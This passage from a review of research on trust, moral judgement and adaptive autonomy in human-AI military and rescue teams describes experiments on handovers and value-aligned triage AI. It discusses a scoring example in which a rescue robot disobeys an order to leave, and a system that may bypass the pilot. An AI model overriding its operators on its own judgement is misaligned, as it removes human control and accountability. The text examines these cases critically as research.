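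Gall and Stanton advise caution with every finding about rank, because when they asked players after each round whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower, the answers barely differed between one-star and three-star agents. They suspect, though, that players were answering on the basis of performance. They also offer another explanation for the preference for juniors: these Australian players disliked taking orders from above, which soldiers may be more used to.

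The experiment also measured reliance rather than trust, and players accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations. Most importantly, the teammates made mistakes but never broke a moral rule. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that people excuse incompetence in a junior machine, but it cannot show that they would excuse cruelty or deceit.

### Building moral judgement into the machine

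To behave well from the start, an AI teammate needs some way to compare actions morally. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model is one candidate. In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Dubljević, one of the model's originators, and his colleagues adapt it for AI. In an NC State announcement, he said they wanted to put the model into a form that programmers could use.

The model divides a moral judgement into parts drawn from three ethical theories. The agent score concerns the character of whoever acts, which is the focus of virtue ethics. The deed score concerns the act itself and whether it respects duties and rights, as in deontology. The consequence score concerns the results, as in consequentialism. The AI gives each possible action a score from 1 to 5 on each part, multiplies the scores by weights that a programmer or user has chosen, and adds them up:

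*moral value = (agent weight × agent score) + (deed weight × deed score) + (consequence weight × consequence score)*

The group illustrates this with a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building. The robot finds one person who is conscious and in severe pain, with a leg trapped under debris, and another who is unconscious with a bleeding head wound. Two more people lie deeper inside, but the robot doesn't know that. The rest of the building could fall at any moment. In every version, the robot amputates the trapped person's leg to free them, and the two people it found first survive.

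The table gives the group's scores. The totals are calculated assuming that the weights add up to 1 and that the parts without a stated weight share the remainder equally.

| What the robot does | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Total if consequence weighs 0.4 | Total if consequence weighs 0.6 | Total if agent weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent and leaves with two people | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
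| Amputates with consent, mentions possible further victims, obeys an order to leave | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Amputates with consent, disobeys the order, searches on and saves all four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

With either of the first two sets of weights, the robot should disobey and keep searching. It should obey and leave if character counts for much more than results, specifically when the agent weight is more than twice the consequence weight.

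With a formula like this, a medic could see a machine's priorities and why it chose as it did, which might help with the pilots' worry about machines whose reasoning they cannot follow. But the result depends heavily on the scores. In this example, the robot gets the same 4 for its deed whether or not it asks before cutting off someone's leg, though many medics would regard consent as the most important moral fact about an amputation.

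The third robot's score also benefits from hindsight, because it risked two lives and succeeded. If the building had collapsed and its consequence score had been 1, its total with the first set of weights would have been 2.8, below the obedient robot's 3.9. With those numbers, it should keep searching only if it expects at least a 69 percent chance of success, and it has no way of knowing whether anyone else is inside. The group acknowledges that nobody can know the consequences in advance, so the robot would have to predict them with an acceptable degree of error.

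Adding the scores also departs from the original theory, which predicts that people judge an action negatively if any of its three parts is bad. In the formula, a good outcome can make up for a terrible deed. With the first set of weights, an act that scores 5 for agent, 1 for deed and 5 for consequence totals 3.8, which is higher than the total for the robot that amputated without consent. A designer could prevent this by ruling out any action whose deed score falls below a minimum, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

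The group says a person must stay in the loop for such choices, set the formula's weights and be ready to justify them. The formula can only evaluate options that something else has generated. The proposal is therefore closer to the tool view than its aim of ethical AI suggests, because a person has made much of the moral decision before the machine applies the formula during the mission.

### When teammates' codes conflict

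Most of this evidence concerns violations, but the drone with one pack of blood could follow all the team's rules and still have to choose between the soldier and the two civilians, because the rules don't determine who should get the blood.

Flathmann and colleagues' process wouldn't necessarily help either. The medic and the operator could explain their beliefs to each other for months and still disagree about whether a comrade comes first, leaving the drone no common code to learn on that point. It could follow the majority, compromise or defer to the senior member, but each of these is a moral choice that someone on the team may reject. The Agent-Deed-Consequence formula has the same limit. It might show the medics that they disagree because one gives more weight to loyalty and the other to need, but it couldn't settle whose weights to use.

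The disagreement could damage trust just as a violation does. If a drone split the blood between the civilians, a medic who puts comrades first would think it had broken a moral rule, even though it had broken no rule that the whole team accepted.

Even if the members of a team agreed with one another, they might not want the AI to copy them. In the strike experiment by Malle's group, participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. An AI that learned from how people judge one another would therefore learn a pattern of blame that people do not apply to machines.

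Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that the team should agree on a procedure instead of a verdict. Before the mission, the team could decide that the drone must ask when two permitted choices sacrifice different people, and must follow the commander's stated priority if nobody replies in time. Everyone could recognise a violation of that procedure, so the drone could build a record of following it. The medic might then trust the drone to do what the team had agreed, even if she thought the commander's priority was wrong.

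## The view that autonomy should rise and fall with the task and the moral stakes

A drone that must ask a medic before choosing between casualties changes its level of autonomy during a mission. It searches the road by itself, stops when it reaches the dilemma, and continues once the medic has answered. Supporters of adaptive autonomy want such changes to be a normal part of the design. An AI teammate would have wide freedom in routine work, and less when the work becomes unpredictable or a decision could lead to deaths.

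This view is appealing because the medic could leave the flying to the drone and keep the choices she doesn't trust it to make. That works only if the drone recognises those choices and she is in a position to make them.

### How a change of autonomy works

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe variable-autonomy designs by what changes, who changes it, how, when and why. Their own design is for robots that search burning buildings, like the remote-controlled one the Rotterdam fire brigade already sends into places too dangerous for its crews.

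In this design, the robot rates each decision's moral sensitivity, which is how far the decision affects people's welfare, rights or values. It makes the decisions it rates low and hands those it rates high to the operator, who can also take over a decision at any time. The handover comes before the decision is made, so that a person is responsible for it from the start.

On the medic's mission, the steps might be:

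1. The drone reaches a decision, such as which of two casualties to fly to.
2. It checks a signal, which could be a rating of moral sensitivity, its confidence in its own judgement, or a rule that the team set before take-off.
3. If the signal crosses a limit, the drone holds its position, describes the options and asks the medic to choose. Otherwise it makes the choice and tells her.
4. The medic answers, or overrules the drone if it has kept a decision that she wants to make.
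5. The drone carries out the choice and returns to its earlier level of autonomy.

Most of the disagreement is about the signal.

### Letting the task set the level

One option is to tie autonomy to how routine the work is. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues surveyed 103 people about ten short scenarios in which an AI teammate helped respond to security incidents, then interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team could set the AI's autonomy for each phase of its work, according to how predictable the tasks are and how much formal procedures govern them. The drone might then have high autonomy on a daily supply run and much less in a search after an attack.

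*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) describes the same research in terms of risk. People wanted the AI to have more autonomy when the stakes were low, and wanted more control themselves when the stakes were high.

A task can be both predictable and risky. Triage, which means sorting casualties by urgency, follows formal procedures, yet it determines who waits and perhaps who dies. Setting the drone's autonomy by predictability would therefore give it more of this work, while setting it by risk would give it less. The survey also recorded what people thought they would want, which may differ from how they would act with an actual machine.

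In the shared-workspace experiment, fifty participants each sorted deliveries of books and documents with an AI teammate in a computer game set in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the AI could fetch the labels for them, so neither could finish the job alone. Each participant worked with one version of the AI for three eight-minute sessions.

Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. The fifth adjusted its level according to how confident it was, how bad a failure would be, what it believed the person was doing, which of them was better at the task, and whether its plan would require the person to do something different. For example, it brought a label if it was sure which colour the person needed, and asked if it was unsure.

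| Level of autonomy | What the AI did when it saw a reason to change task | Average team score | How people responded to its messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carried on or stood idle | 206.0 | It sent none |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 | Reacted to 27% |
| Moderate | Suggested a task and waited | 203.3 | Accepted 66% |
| High | Switched task and informed the person | 210.9 | Answered 15% |
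| Adaptive | Moved between these levels | 220.0 | Accepted 42% |

The adaptive version had the highest average score, but none of the score differences was statistically significant. Each version had only ten participants, and scores varied widely within every group. The adaptive and high-autonomy teams accepted significantly more deliveries than the other three. That supports giving the AI more freedom in this game, but it is weak evidence that varying its autonomy works better than keeping it high.

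Participants rated the adaptive AI the most intelligent. It scored 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the high-autonomy version, but only its difference from the AI with no autonomy was statistically significant. It scored 3.9 for capability, below the moderate-autonomy version's 4.5.

The low-autonomy AI shows how asking people for help can go wrong. It sent 2,181 questions over 30 sessions, about nine a minute, and people reacted to 598 of them. Participants said they often missed its messages because they were busy with their own part of the job. Its teams had the lowest average score, below even the teams whose AI never asked anything. People were also irritated when the AI suggested they change what they were doing, and some said it should fit in with their plans instead.

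A flight-simulator study gives more encouraging figures. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants fly a simulated fighter jet on a mission to strike several ground targets. They flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended when it should take over. They could accept or reject each recommendation.

Average performance was 64 percent without help, 81 percent with the autopilot and 89 percent with the AI. Participants missed a third of their strikes when flying alone, 13 percent with the autopilot and 8 percent with the AI. They rated their workload at 14.4 out of 20 when flying alone, 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the AI. They rated their alertness at 2.8 out of 5 when flying alone and 4.4 with the AI.

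This was a pilot study, and practice may explain part of the improvement, because the mission stayed largely the same and the study lists the AI flights last in each round of three. Some of the benefit may also have come from better automation rather than from changing control at the right moments, since the AI could fly the jet to its next objective and the simpler autopilot could not.

### Letting the moral stakes set the level

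Neither experiment varied how much moral weight a decision carried. For morally weighty decisions, Hauptman proposes in *Adaptive Autonomy as a Means for Implementing Shared Ethics in Human-AI Teams* that the team's ethical code and the AI's role should determine when and how the AI changes its level of autonomy. Suppose that under the code, a wounded prisoner has the same claim to treatment as a wounded comrade. The drone could search alone until it found one of each, then ask the medic who should get the blood.

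The team has already agreed on the basis for this kind of trigger, so people could tell whether the drone had followed it. But the drone also needs an instruction for cases the code does not cover, which will include many dilemmas. It may ask too often if it asks whenever the code is unclear, but if it acts whenever the code does not forbid it, it may decide the hardest cases alone.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, start from trust rather than from a code. They point out that most researchers study how to raise people's trust in a robot, but a team needs enough trust for its next task. That amount changes during a mission. A medic might trust the drone enough to map an empty building but not enough to fly low over a crowd, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

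If trust falls short, the team can try to build it, or it can take back control so that it needs less. For example, a medic might need to trust a drone at 8 out of 10 to let it choose between casualties, but only at 5 to let it carry blood to a person she names. If her trust is at 6, raising it to 8 might take months of missions, and it might not be possible at all. If she chooses the casualty herself, she needs only 5, and the drone can leave at once.

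Webb and Hunt think some decisions will always require more trust than a robot can or should have. In one of their examples, a robot must either keep watching a target building or help evacuate a civilian. They think interpreting values in such a situation is a human responsibility, so the robot should pass the decision to a person.

Webb and Hunt want teams to settle the rules in a written plan before a mission. The plan would state which tasks the robot may do alone, which conditions would lower its autonomy, what it must report, and who is responsible for what. For instance, an unreliable drone near civilians would have to give up control, while a slow rover in an empty building could keep it. Teams formed in an emergency would have little time to write such a plan, so Webb and Hunt suggest that fire services and armed forces standardise the rules in advance.

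Their robot would also estimate how far its teammates trust it. Signs of falling trust would include people delegating fewer tasks, watching it more closely, overriding it more often or keeping their distance. Most of these signs measure reliance rather than trust, so the drone might keep its autonomy because it mistook the medic being too busy to supervise it for trust.

If the medic takes back control, she can rely mostly on capacity trust, but she still has to trust the drone to recognise the dilemma, stop, and describe both options honestly. Trusting it to be honest is a form of moral trust, so the handover reduces her need for moral trust but doesn't remove it.

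### Two robots in a burning building

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested handovers based on moral sensitivity. Each of the 72 participants supervised two robots, one after the other, in simulated fires. In missions of up to 15 minutes, the participant and the robot had to find and rescue the victims in a building with 14 offices before it collapsed.

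The team had to make four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching for victims or concentrate on the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured. The last two could put firefighters' lives at risk to save others.

To give the robots a way of rating these decisions, the researchers first asked experienced firefighters which facts mattered most. They then had 54 people rate versions of each decision from 0, for not morally sensitive, to 6, for extremely sensitive. From the answers they derived a formula for each kind of decision. This is the one for sending firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, where *R* is the number of minutes until the building is likely to collapse:

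*moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)*

The same 54 people said how comfortable they would be if a robot made each decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers therefore set one robot to hand over decisions rated above 3.5 and the other to hand over those rated above 5.0, limits roughly equally far from 4.2.

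In a hot building where the victim is far from the source of the fire, neither deduction applies, and the formula gives these results:

| Minutes to collapse | Moral sensitivity | Robot with a limit of 3.5 | Robot with a limit of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

The less autonomous robot starts to hand this decision over to people when about 59 minutes remain, and the more autonomous one when about 29 remain. In the half hour between, people would decide only if they were working with the less autonomous robot. In a building below the temperature threshold, the rating never rises above 4.56, so the more autonomous robot would never hand over a rescue decision there, even seconds before the collapse.

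Participants could overrule either robot by taking a decision for themselves or giving one back to it. All of them saw the situation, the options and the moral sensitivity rating. One group saw nothing more, and a second also saw how much each fact had contributed to the rating. A third group was given the explanation with the most ethical content, which showed the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

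| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions given to people | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Capacity trust (out of 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Moral trust (out of 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Meaningful human control score | 50.58% | 46.90% |

Participants had significantly more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, but the difference in capacity trust was not significant. So asking more often did not make the robot seem less competent. Most participants rescued every victim, and neither autonomy nor explanations affected how many they saved, so better results are unlikely to explain the difference in moral trust.

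This result differs from the one in Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone missions, where participants trusted the AI about equally whether it advised or decided. Each of those participants saw only one arrangement, whereas the firefighting participants worked with both robots. Being able to compare the robots may have made the difference in autonomy matter more.

Participants also overruled the more autonomous robot more often and said they agreed less with its allocations. But they intervened far less often than the researchers thought they should. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated 4.2 or higher, participants took it back only 27 percent of the time on average, though individuals varied greatly. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people struggled to act on their responsibility, and recommend that the robot hand over more decisions instead of waiting for people to claim them.

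Explaining the consequences made people take more decisions for themselves, especially when the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated above 4.1. Explaining how the rating had come about had no such effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how much people said they trusted the robot. One person who saw the consequences said of a decision they took back that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

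The researchers wrote the explanations of consequences by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the game. A robot in a real fire would have to predict the consequences itself. If its predictions were wrong, its explanations might lead people to take the wrong decisions back from the robot, or to make the wrong choice after taking one back.

Only 38 participants (52.78 percent) noticed any difference between the robots, although one left people nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues infer that people prefer more involvement, but the 22 who preferred the less autonomous robot were less than a third of all participants.

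Many people missed the difference, which is also a problem for calibration. Someone who doesn't know how often a robot decides alone cannot easily judge whether it has the right amount of freedom. If a software update raised the limit on the medic's drone from 3.5 to 5.0, she might not realise that the drone was now making choices she used to make.

The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34. Their choices did not affect real lives. The experiment compared two adaptive robots with different limits and included no robot that always asked or never asked. It therefore suggests that a lower limit earns slightly more moral trust than a higher one, but it cannot show that adaptive autonomy earns more than a fixed level would. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would not want to make nearly every decision, but they did not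 test this.

### What counts as meaningful human control

The experiment also examined whether people kept the kind of control that would justify holding them responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a person can be part of a process without controlling it. For example, someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has no basis for deciding whether to press it. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

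**Tracking** means that the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the medic's reason for sending the drone is to help whoever is most badly hurt, it should change course when it finds someone worse off. It must also respond to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a drone might seem to recognise civilians when it had only learned to detect bright clothing.

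**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers at dusk but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts the responsibility but believes that the drone works equally well at any hour. In this case, nobody satisfies the condition.

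These conditions do not require a person to approve each act. A commander who understood the drone and set its priorities before take-off could keep meaningful control without communicating with it again. The conditions also do not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly used an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack could have meaningful control of it, which is why she would be culpable.

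Verhagen and colleagues' score covers tracing. It combines five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control participants felt they had, from seven survey questions on matters such as time pressure
- how well they knew the situation, from a quiz during the mission
- how well they understood the robot, from the same quiz
- how often they intervened, or refrained from intervening, correctly
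- how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot

The final score is the lowest of the five, on the reasoning that a strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another. For example, an operator who feels fully responsible but has no idea what the robot will do next is not in control of it. A participant with 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.75 would score 0.5 because of a poor understanding of the robot.

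Understanding of the robot was the lowest measure in 39 percent of cases, more than any other. The feeling of control was lowest in 26 percent of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12 percent with the more autonomous one, presumably because the less autonomous robot left people more decisions to make under time pressure. Correct intervention was lowest in 19 percent of cases with the more autonomous robot, compared with 1 percent with the less autonomous one.

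The less autonomous robot's higher overall score was statistically significant, but the scoring method may explain some of the difference. The researchers treated 4.2 as the point above which a person should decide. The less autonomous robot handed over every decision rated above 3.5, so a participant who never touched a control would have received full marks for intervening correctly. The same participant would have lost marks with the more autonomous robot for every decision rated from 4.2 to 5.0.

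Before running the experiment, the researchers discussed this method with five experts on meaningful human control. The experts thought it useful, but described control as a matter of degree and objected to setting a pass mark. They also preferred the separate measures, since a single number doesn't show what needs fixing. Here the separate measures are more useful than the gap of less than four points between the robots. The measures suggest that operators of either robot need to understand it better, and that giving operators more decisions may overload them.

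### When the rating is wrong

Adjusting autonomy this way depends on the machine detecting when a decision is morally sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues (2024) call it a hit when the robot treats a sensitive decision as routine and the operator steps in, and a miss when she doesn't. If she takes over a decision that really was routine, they call it a false alarm.

Suppose the drone wrongly treats 20 dilemmas as routine over several months, and the medic catches 14 of them, a hit rate of 70 percent. If she also takes over 21 decisions that were routine, only 14 of her 35 interventions, or 40 percent, were necessary. Two of the five experts said the hit rate was important for meaningful human control but the share of necessary interventions was not, because a person who intervenes unnecessarily is still in control. That is a reasonable judgement about responsibility, but each unnecessary intervention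 takes time she might need for a patient.

The experts also agreed that it matters why an operator misses a dilemma. If she was overloaded, the system had given her more work than she could handle. If nothing on her screen could have indicated that the decision was sensitive, holding her responsible would be unfair, and the designer may be the right person to blame.

The rescue formula shows how such errors can arise. It doesn't include the number of victims, so an office with one injured person gets the same rating as one with three. The rating falls when a victim is closer to the fire, although many people would probably expect that to make the decision harder. The formula was meant only to be reasonable and easy to interpret, but a more elaborate one would still have to start from people's opinions about what is sensitive.

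People's opinions may differ most in the cases that matter. If half of a group rates a decision at 2 and the other half at 6, the average is 4, and the more autonomous robot makes the decision itself. Yet that split might be the best evidence that the robot has met an ethical dilemma. Designers could have a robot hand over decisions when the ratings are far apart as well as when they are high.

A decision can rate high on moral stakes without being difficult. Whether a drone reports a wounded civilian can greatly affect that person's welfare, but the medic's team has already agreed on what the drone should do. Stopping to ask the medic would delay the drone without making its decision more ethical.

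### When the person is not ready to decide

Even when the rating is correct, the handover to a human can fail. Reading the robot's explanation takes time, and Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that an overloaded operator may miss moral decisions. The shared-workspace experiment suggests this could happen easily, since participants ignored most of the low-autonomy AI's questions even in a game about sorting books. A medic treating a wound would have less attention to spare.

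The designer therefore has to decide what the machine does if nobody answers. A drone that waits may let all three casualties die. One that follows the commander's stated priority will save someone, but the commander then made that choice before the mission, without knowing who the casualties would be. Lowering the limit for handovers doesn't solve this, because it produces more questions and probably leaves more of them unanswered. Paul and colleagues say their system may let the AI bypass the pilot when there is too little time for a human decision.

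A handover also needs a working connection. Webb and Hunt describe an earlier experiment in which 22 people each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two robots, and the experimenters interrupted some participants' communication with the robots. One participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A robot that stayed nearby without responding made people more frustrated. A medic who lets the drone work alone because she thinks she can always take over would have misplaced her trust if the next ridge blocks her radio.

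Even with a good connection, she may not know enough to choose well. She has been treating a patient while the drone searched, and she now receives a message that it has found a soldier and two civilians and that she must respond. The drone has information about their wounds and the ground around them that she lacks. If she simply picks the top option on the screen, she is doing little more than someone who presses a button when a light comes on, but an inquiry will record the decision as hers.

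More information would help, but the drone has to choose which facts to give her. It could report that the blood will almost certainly save the soldier, or that giving it to him will leave two civilians to die. Both are true, and they may lead her to different choices. Verhagen and colleagues require a robot's explanations to make people aware of the moral issue without biasing their decision, but they do not show how to write an explanation that does both.

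Regular reports during the search would leave her less to learn at the moment of decision. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree in advance what a robot will report and when it must signal uncertainty. The flight-simulator figures suggest that changing control need not make people less alert, but those participants flew the same jet throughout, whereas the medic has other work to do. She might need a colleague whose only task is to follow the drone, which would use up some of the labour the drone was supposed to save.

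A team can also reduce the number of decisions it needs to hand over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that engineers can keep a self-driving car under meaningful control by giving it a separate lane, so that the car never encounters cyclists it can't handle safely. The medic's commander could assign a second drone to the road or load two more packs of blood.

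## The view that people will rely on an AI that shares their values

A medic who is busy with a patient may not answer when her drone asks whom to help next. If the drone has to choose anyway, someone must already have decided whose priorities it will follow. In its In the Moment research programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is testing whether the drone should follow the priorities of the person relying on it.

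The programme deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that received more than 200 gunshot victims after the 2017 attack on a Las Vegas concert. A small team had to decide within hours whom to treat first.

DARPA hypothesizes that people will delegate ethically hard decisions to a decision-maker whose priorities resemble their own. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. Turek looks for the sources of trust in human characteristics that engineers could encode in a machine, such as risk tolerance, rule following and values, whereas AI researchers often look for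 them in technical performance, such as error rates. The machine would copy an individual's priorities, so it would not need a code that the whole team shares.

### Two medics who agree on the facts

In an invented example, two medics, Hale and Ortiz, have two casualties and can treat only one at a time. One is a sergeant from their own unit and the other a corporal from an allied army. Both medics estimate that being treated first would raise the sergeant's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the corporal's by 45.

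Hale ignores which unit a patient belongs to, so he treats the corporal. Ortiz thinks she owes her own unit something extra, so she adds 10 points for membership. This raises the sergeant's score to 50, above the corporal's 45, and she treats the sergeant.

Suppose engineers build one AI with Hale's priorities and another with Ortiz's, and test both on 100 pairs of casualties. The medics disagree about 30 of the pairs.

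| | AI with Hale's priorities | AI with Ortiz's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of who will survive | 95% | 95% |
| Choices that match Hale's | 100% | 70% |
| Choices that match Ortiz's | 70% | 100% |

The two AIs are equally accurate about survival, so their accuracy gives neither medic a reason to prefer one. To score the choices as well, the engineers would need an answer key, and whoever wrote it would have to side with Hale or Ortiz on those 30 pairs. If the key came from a majority vote of experts, Ortiz would learn only whether most experts agree with her.

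Ortiz can check whether an AI's choices match her own. This gives her a kind of track record for dilemmas, although agreement does not show that either of them is right.

### Measuring a person's priorities

Decision-making attributes are measurable priorities, such as the weight given to merit or group membership, that lead experts to choose differently on the same facts. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four for military medics:

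- **Merit focus** is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far she ranks them by their ties to her own unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating those she has found.

Researchers measure an attribute by giving a person a series of hard choices, called probes. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) wrote ten probes to measure how much a medic cares about saving the most lives. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. People who score high tend to favour patients with a good chance of survival, while people who score low favour whoever is most critically hurt.

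A single answer reveals little, because the same person may choose differently from case to case. Cohn and colleagues therefore describe each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how often a person's choices fall at each point on the scale. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes, which was too many to be practical, so they used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve with kernel density estimation.

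They also assume that an attribute stays the same when behaviour changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough others are safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because a researcher could attribute many inconsistent choices to one priority applied in different circumstances. A better test is whether the scores predict what people do in other settings. McVay and colleagues report that participants' scores predicted both the order in which they treated patients in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise and their decisions about evacuation.

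### Setting an AI to match

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, by Hu, Ray and colleagues, supplied an early set of 62 triage scenarios, labelled with six attributes that include fairness and moral desert. Researchers at Kitware, the company that employs several of them, later developed a method that keeps a language model from making the choice directly. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe how it works, using general moral questions instead of triage:

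1. The model receives a question, the possible responses, the definition of an attribute and five similar examples that already have scores.
2. It writes out its reasoning, then scores every response on that attribute.
3. It does the same for each other attribute.
4. A simple formula picks the response whose scores are closest to the person's own, which serve as the target.

With two attributes, the formula is the ordinary distance between two points on a graph:

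*distance = √[(affiliation score − affiliation target)² + (merit score − merit target)²]*

Suppose Ortiz's targets are 0.8 for affiliation and 0.3 for merit. Treating a soldier from her unit who caused the accident scores 1 for affiliation and 0 for merit, which is a distance of 0.36 from her targets. Treating a blameless stranger scores 0 for affiliation and 1 for merit, a distance of 1.06. The AI would treat the soldier because that choice is closer to her targets. Engineers could adapt the AI to another medic by changing only the targets.

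Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, apply the method to battlefield cases. They judge the match by comparing the average value of the AI's choices with the target, which on a scale from 0 to 1 gives:

*alignment score = 1 − the gap between the average and the target*

If the target for affiliation is 0.9, the score is 0.9 when the AI's choices average 0.8 and 0.3 when they average 0.2. On average, the adjusted AI scored 31 percent better than a language model that chose for itself.

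Cohn and colleagues found that scores based on a single target number bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even when the AI's decisions were meant to be a perfect match. They switched to comparing whole distributions with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* is how often the person makes each kind of choice, *q* is how often the AI does, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

*divergence = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)*

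The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In a simplified case, if Ortiz puts her own unit first 80 percent of the time, an AI that always does so has a divergence of 0.11 from her, and one that does so 20 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.28.

Both measures compare overall patterns, so they can miss disagreements about individual patients. For example, a medic might put her own unit first only when the wounds are equally severe, which happens in half of all cases. An AI that put her unit first in a random half of cases could score as an excellent match, even though the two would often choose different patients.

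### Does a closer match raise trust?

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and measured how much each cared about the number of lives saved and about survivors' quality of life. Participants then saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers and rated how far they trusted them. A closer match between a participant's values and a decision-maker's did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team attributed this to having too few probes, about 12 per attribute, and noted that participants often found the scenarios unclear.

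For the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and added estimates of how badly each patient was hurt. A closer match on the number of lives saved now predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. The researchers then recalculated the scores with a new method that used a larger group's answers to the same probes, and found an effect for both attributes. They developed that method after seeing the disappointing result, so the finding for both attributes needs to be tested again in a new study.

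Amy Summerville and her colleagues reported two more studies in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in October 2025. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario, a closer match between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes. The second made the medicine more realistic and added two types of AI decision-maker. A closer match again predicted trust, along with willingness to use the AI.

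McVay and colleagues' study is the most relevant to soldiers. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then showed that person decisions by an AI set close to those attributes, an AI set far from them and an unadjusted AI. Participants rated their trust in each.

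A closer match predicted more trust, with an effect size (*r*) of 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. If these are ordinary correlations, the match accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

The effect on delegation looks larger. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the unadjusted one, they picked the matched AI 85 percent of the time. The odds of preferring it rose 2.75-fold with each unit of alignment. But a forced choice between two AIs doesn't show whether a medic would rather have made the decision herself.

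Smith and colleagues ran a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training, 218 from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's online labour market. Each participant made a series of triage choices, then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite kind of choice in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 percent. The correlations were again small, at 0.15 for the Reddit group and 0.22 for the Amazon group.

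The pilot also varied whether participants saw explanations. Trust was somewhat lower without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest the opposite. Compared with having an explanation behind a button, having none cut the odds of a higher rating by 36 percent among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 10 percent among those who agreed. That difference was not significant either, so the pilot does not settle who benefits from explanations.

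These studies make it likely that people trust a decision-maker somewhat more when it chooses as they would. But if trust ratings partly measure agreement, as the experiment with robot moral advisers suggested, an AI built to agree with a person will be rated highly almost by definition. Whether people delegate decisions to the AI is therefore a better test of trust than how they rate it, particularly if they can also refuse to delegate at all.

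### The British trials

In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran trials with DARPA's tools at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment among the participants.

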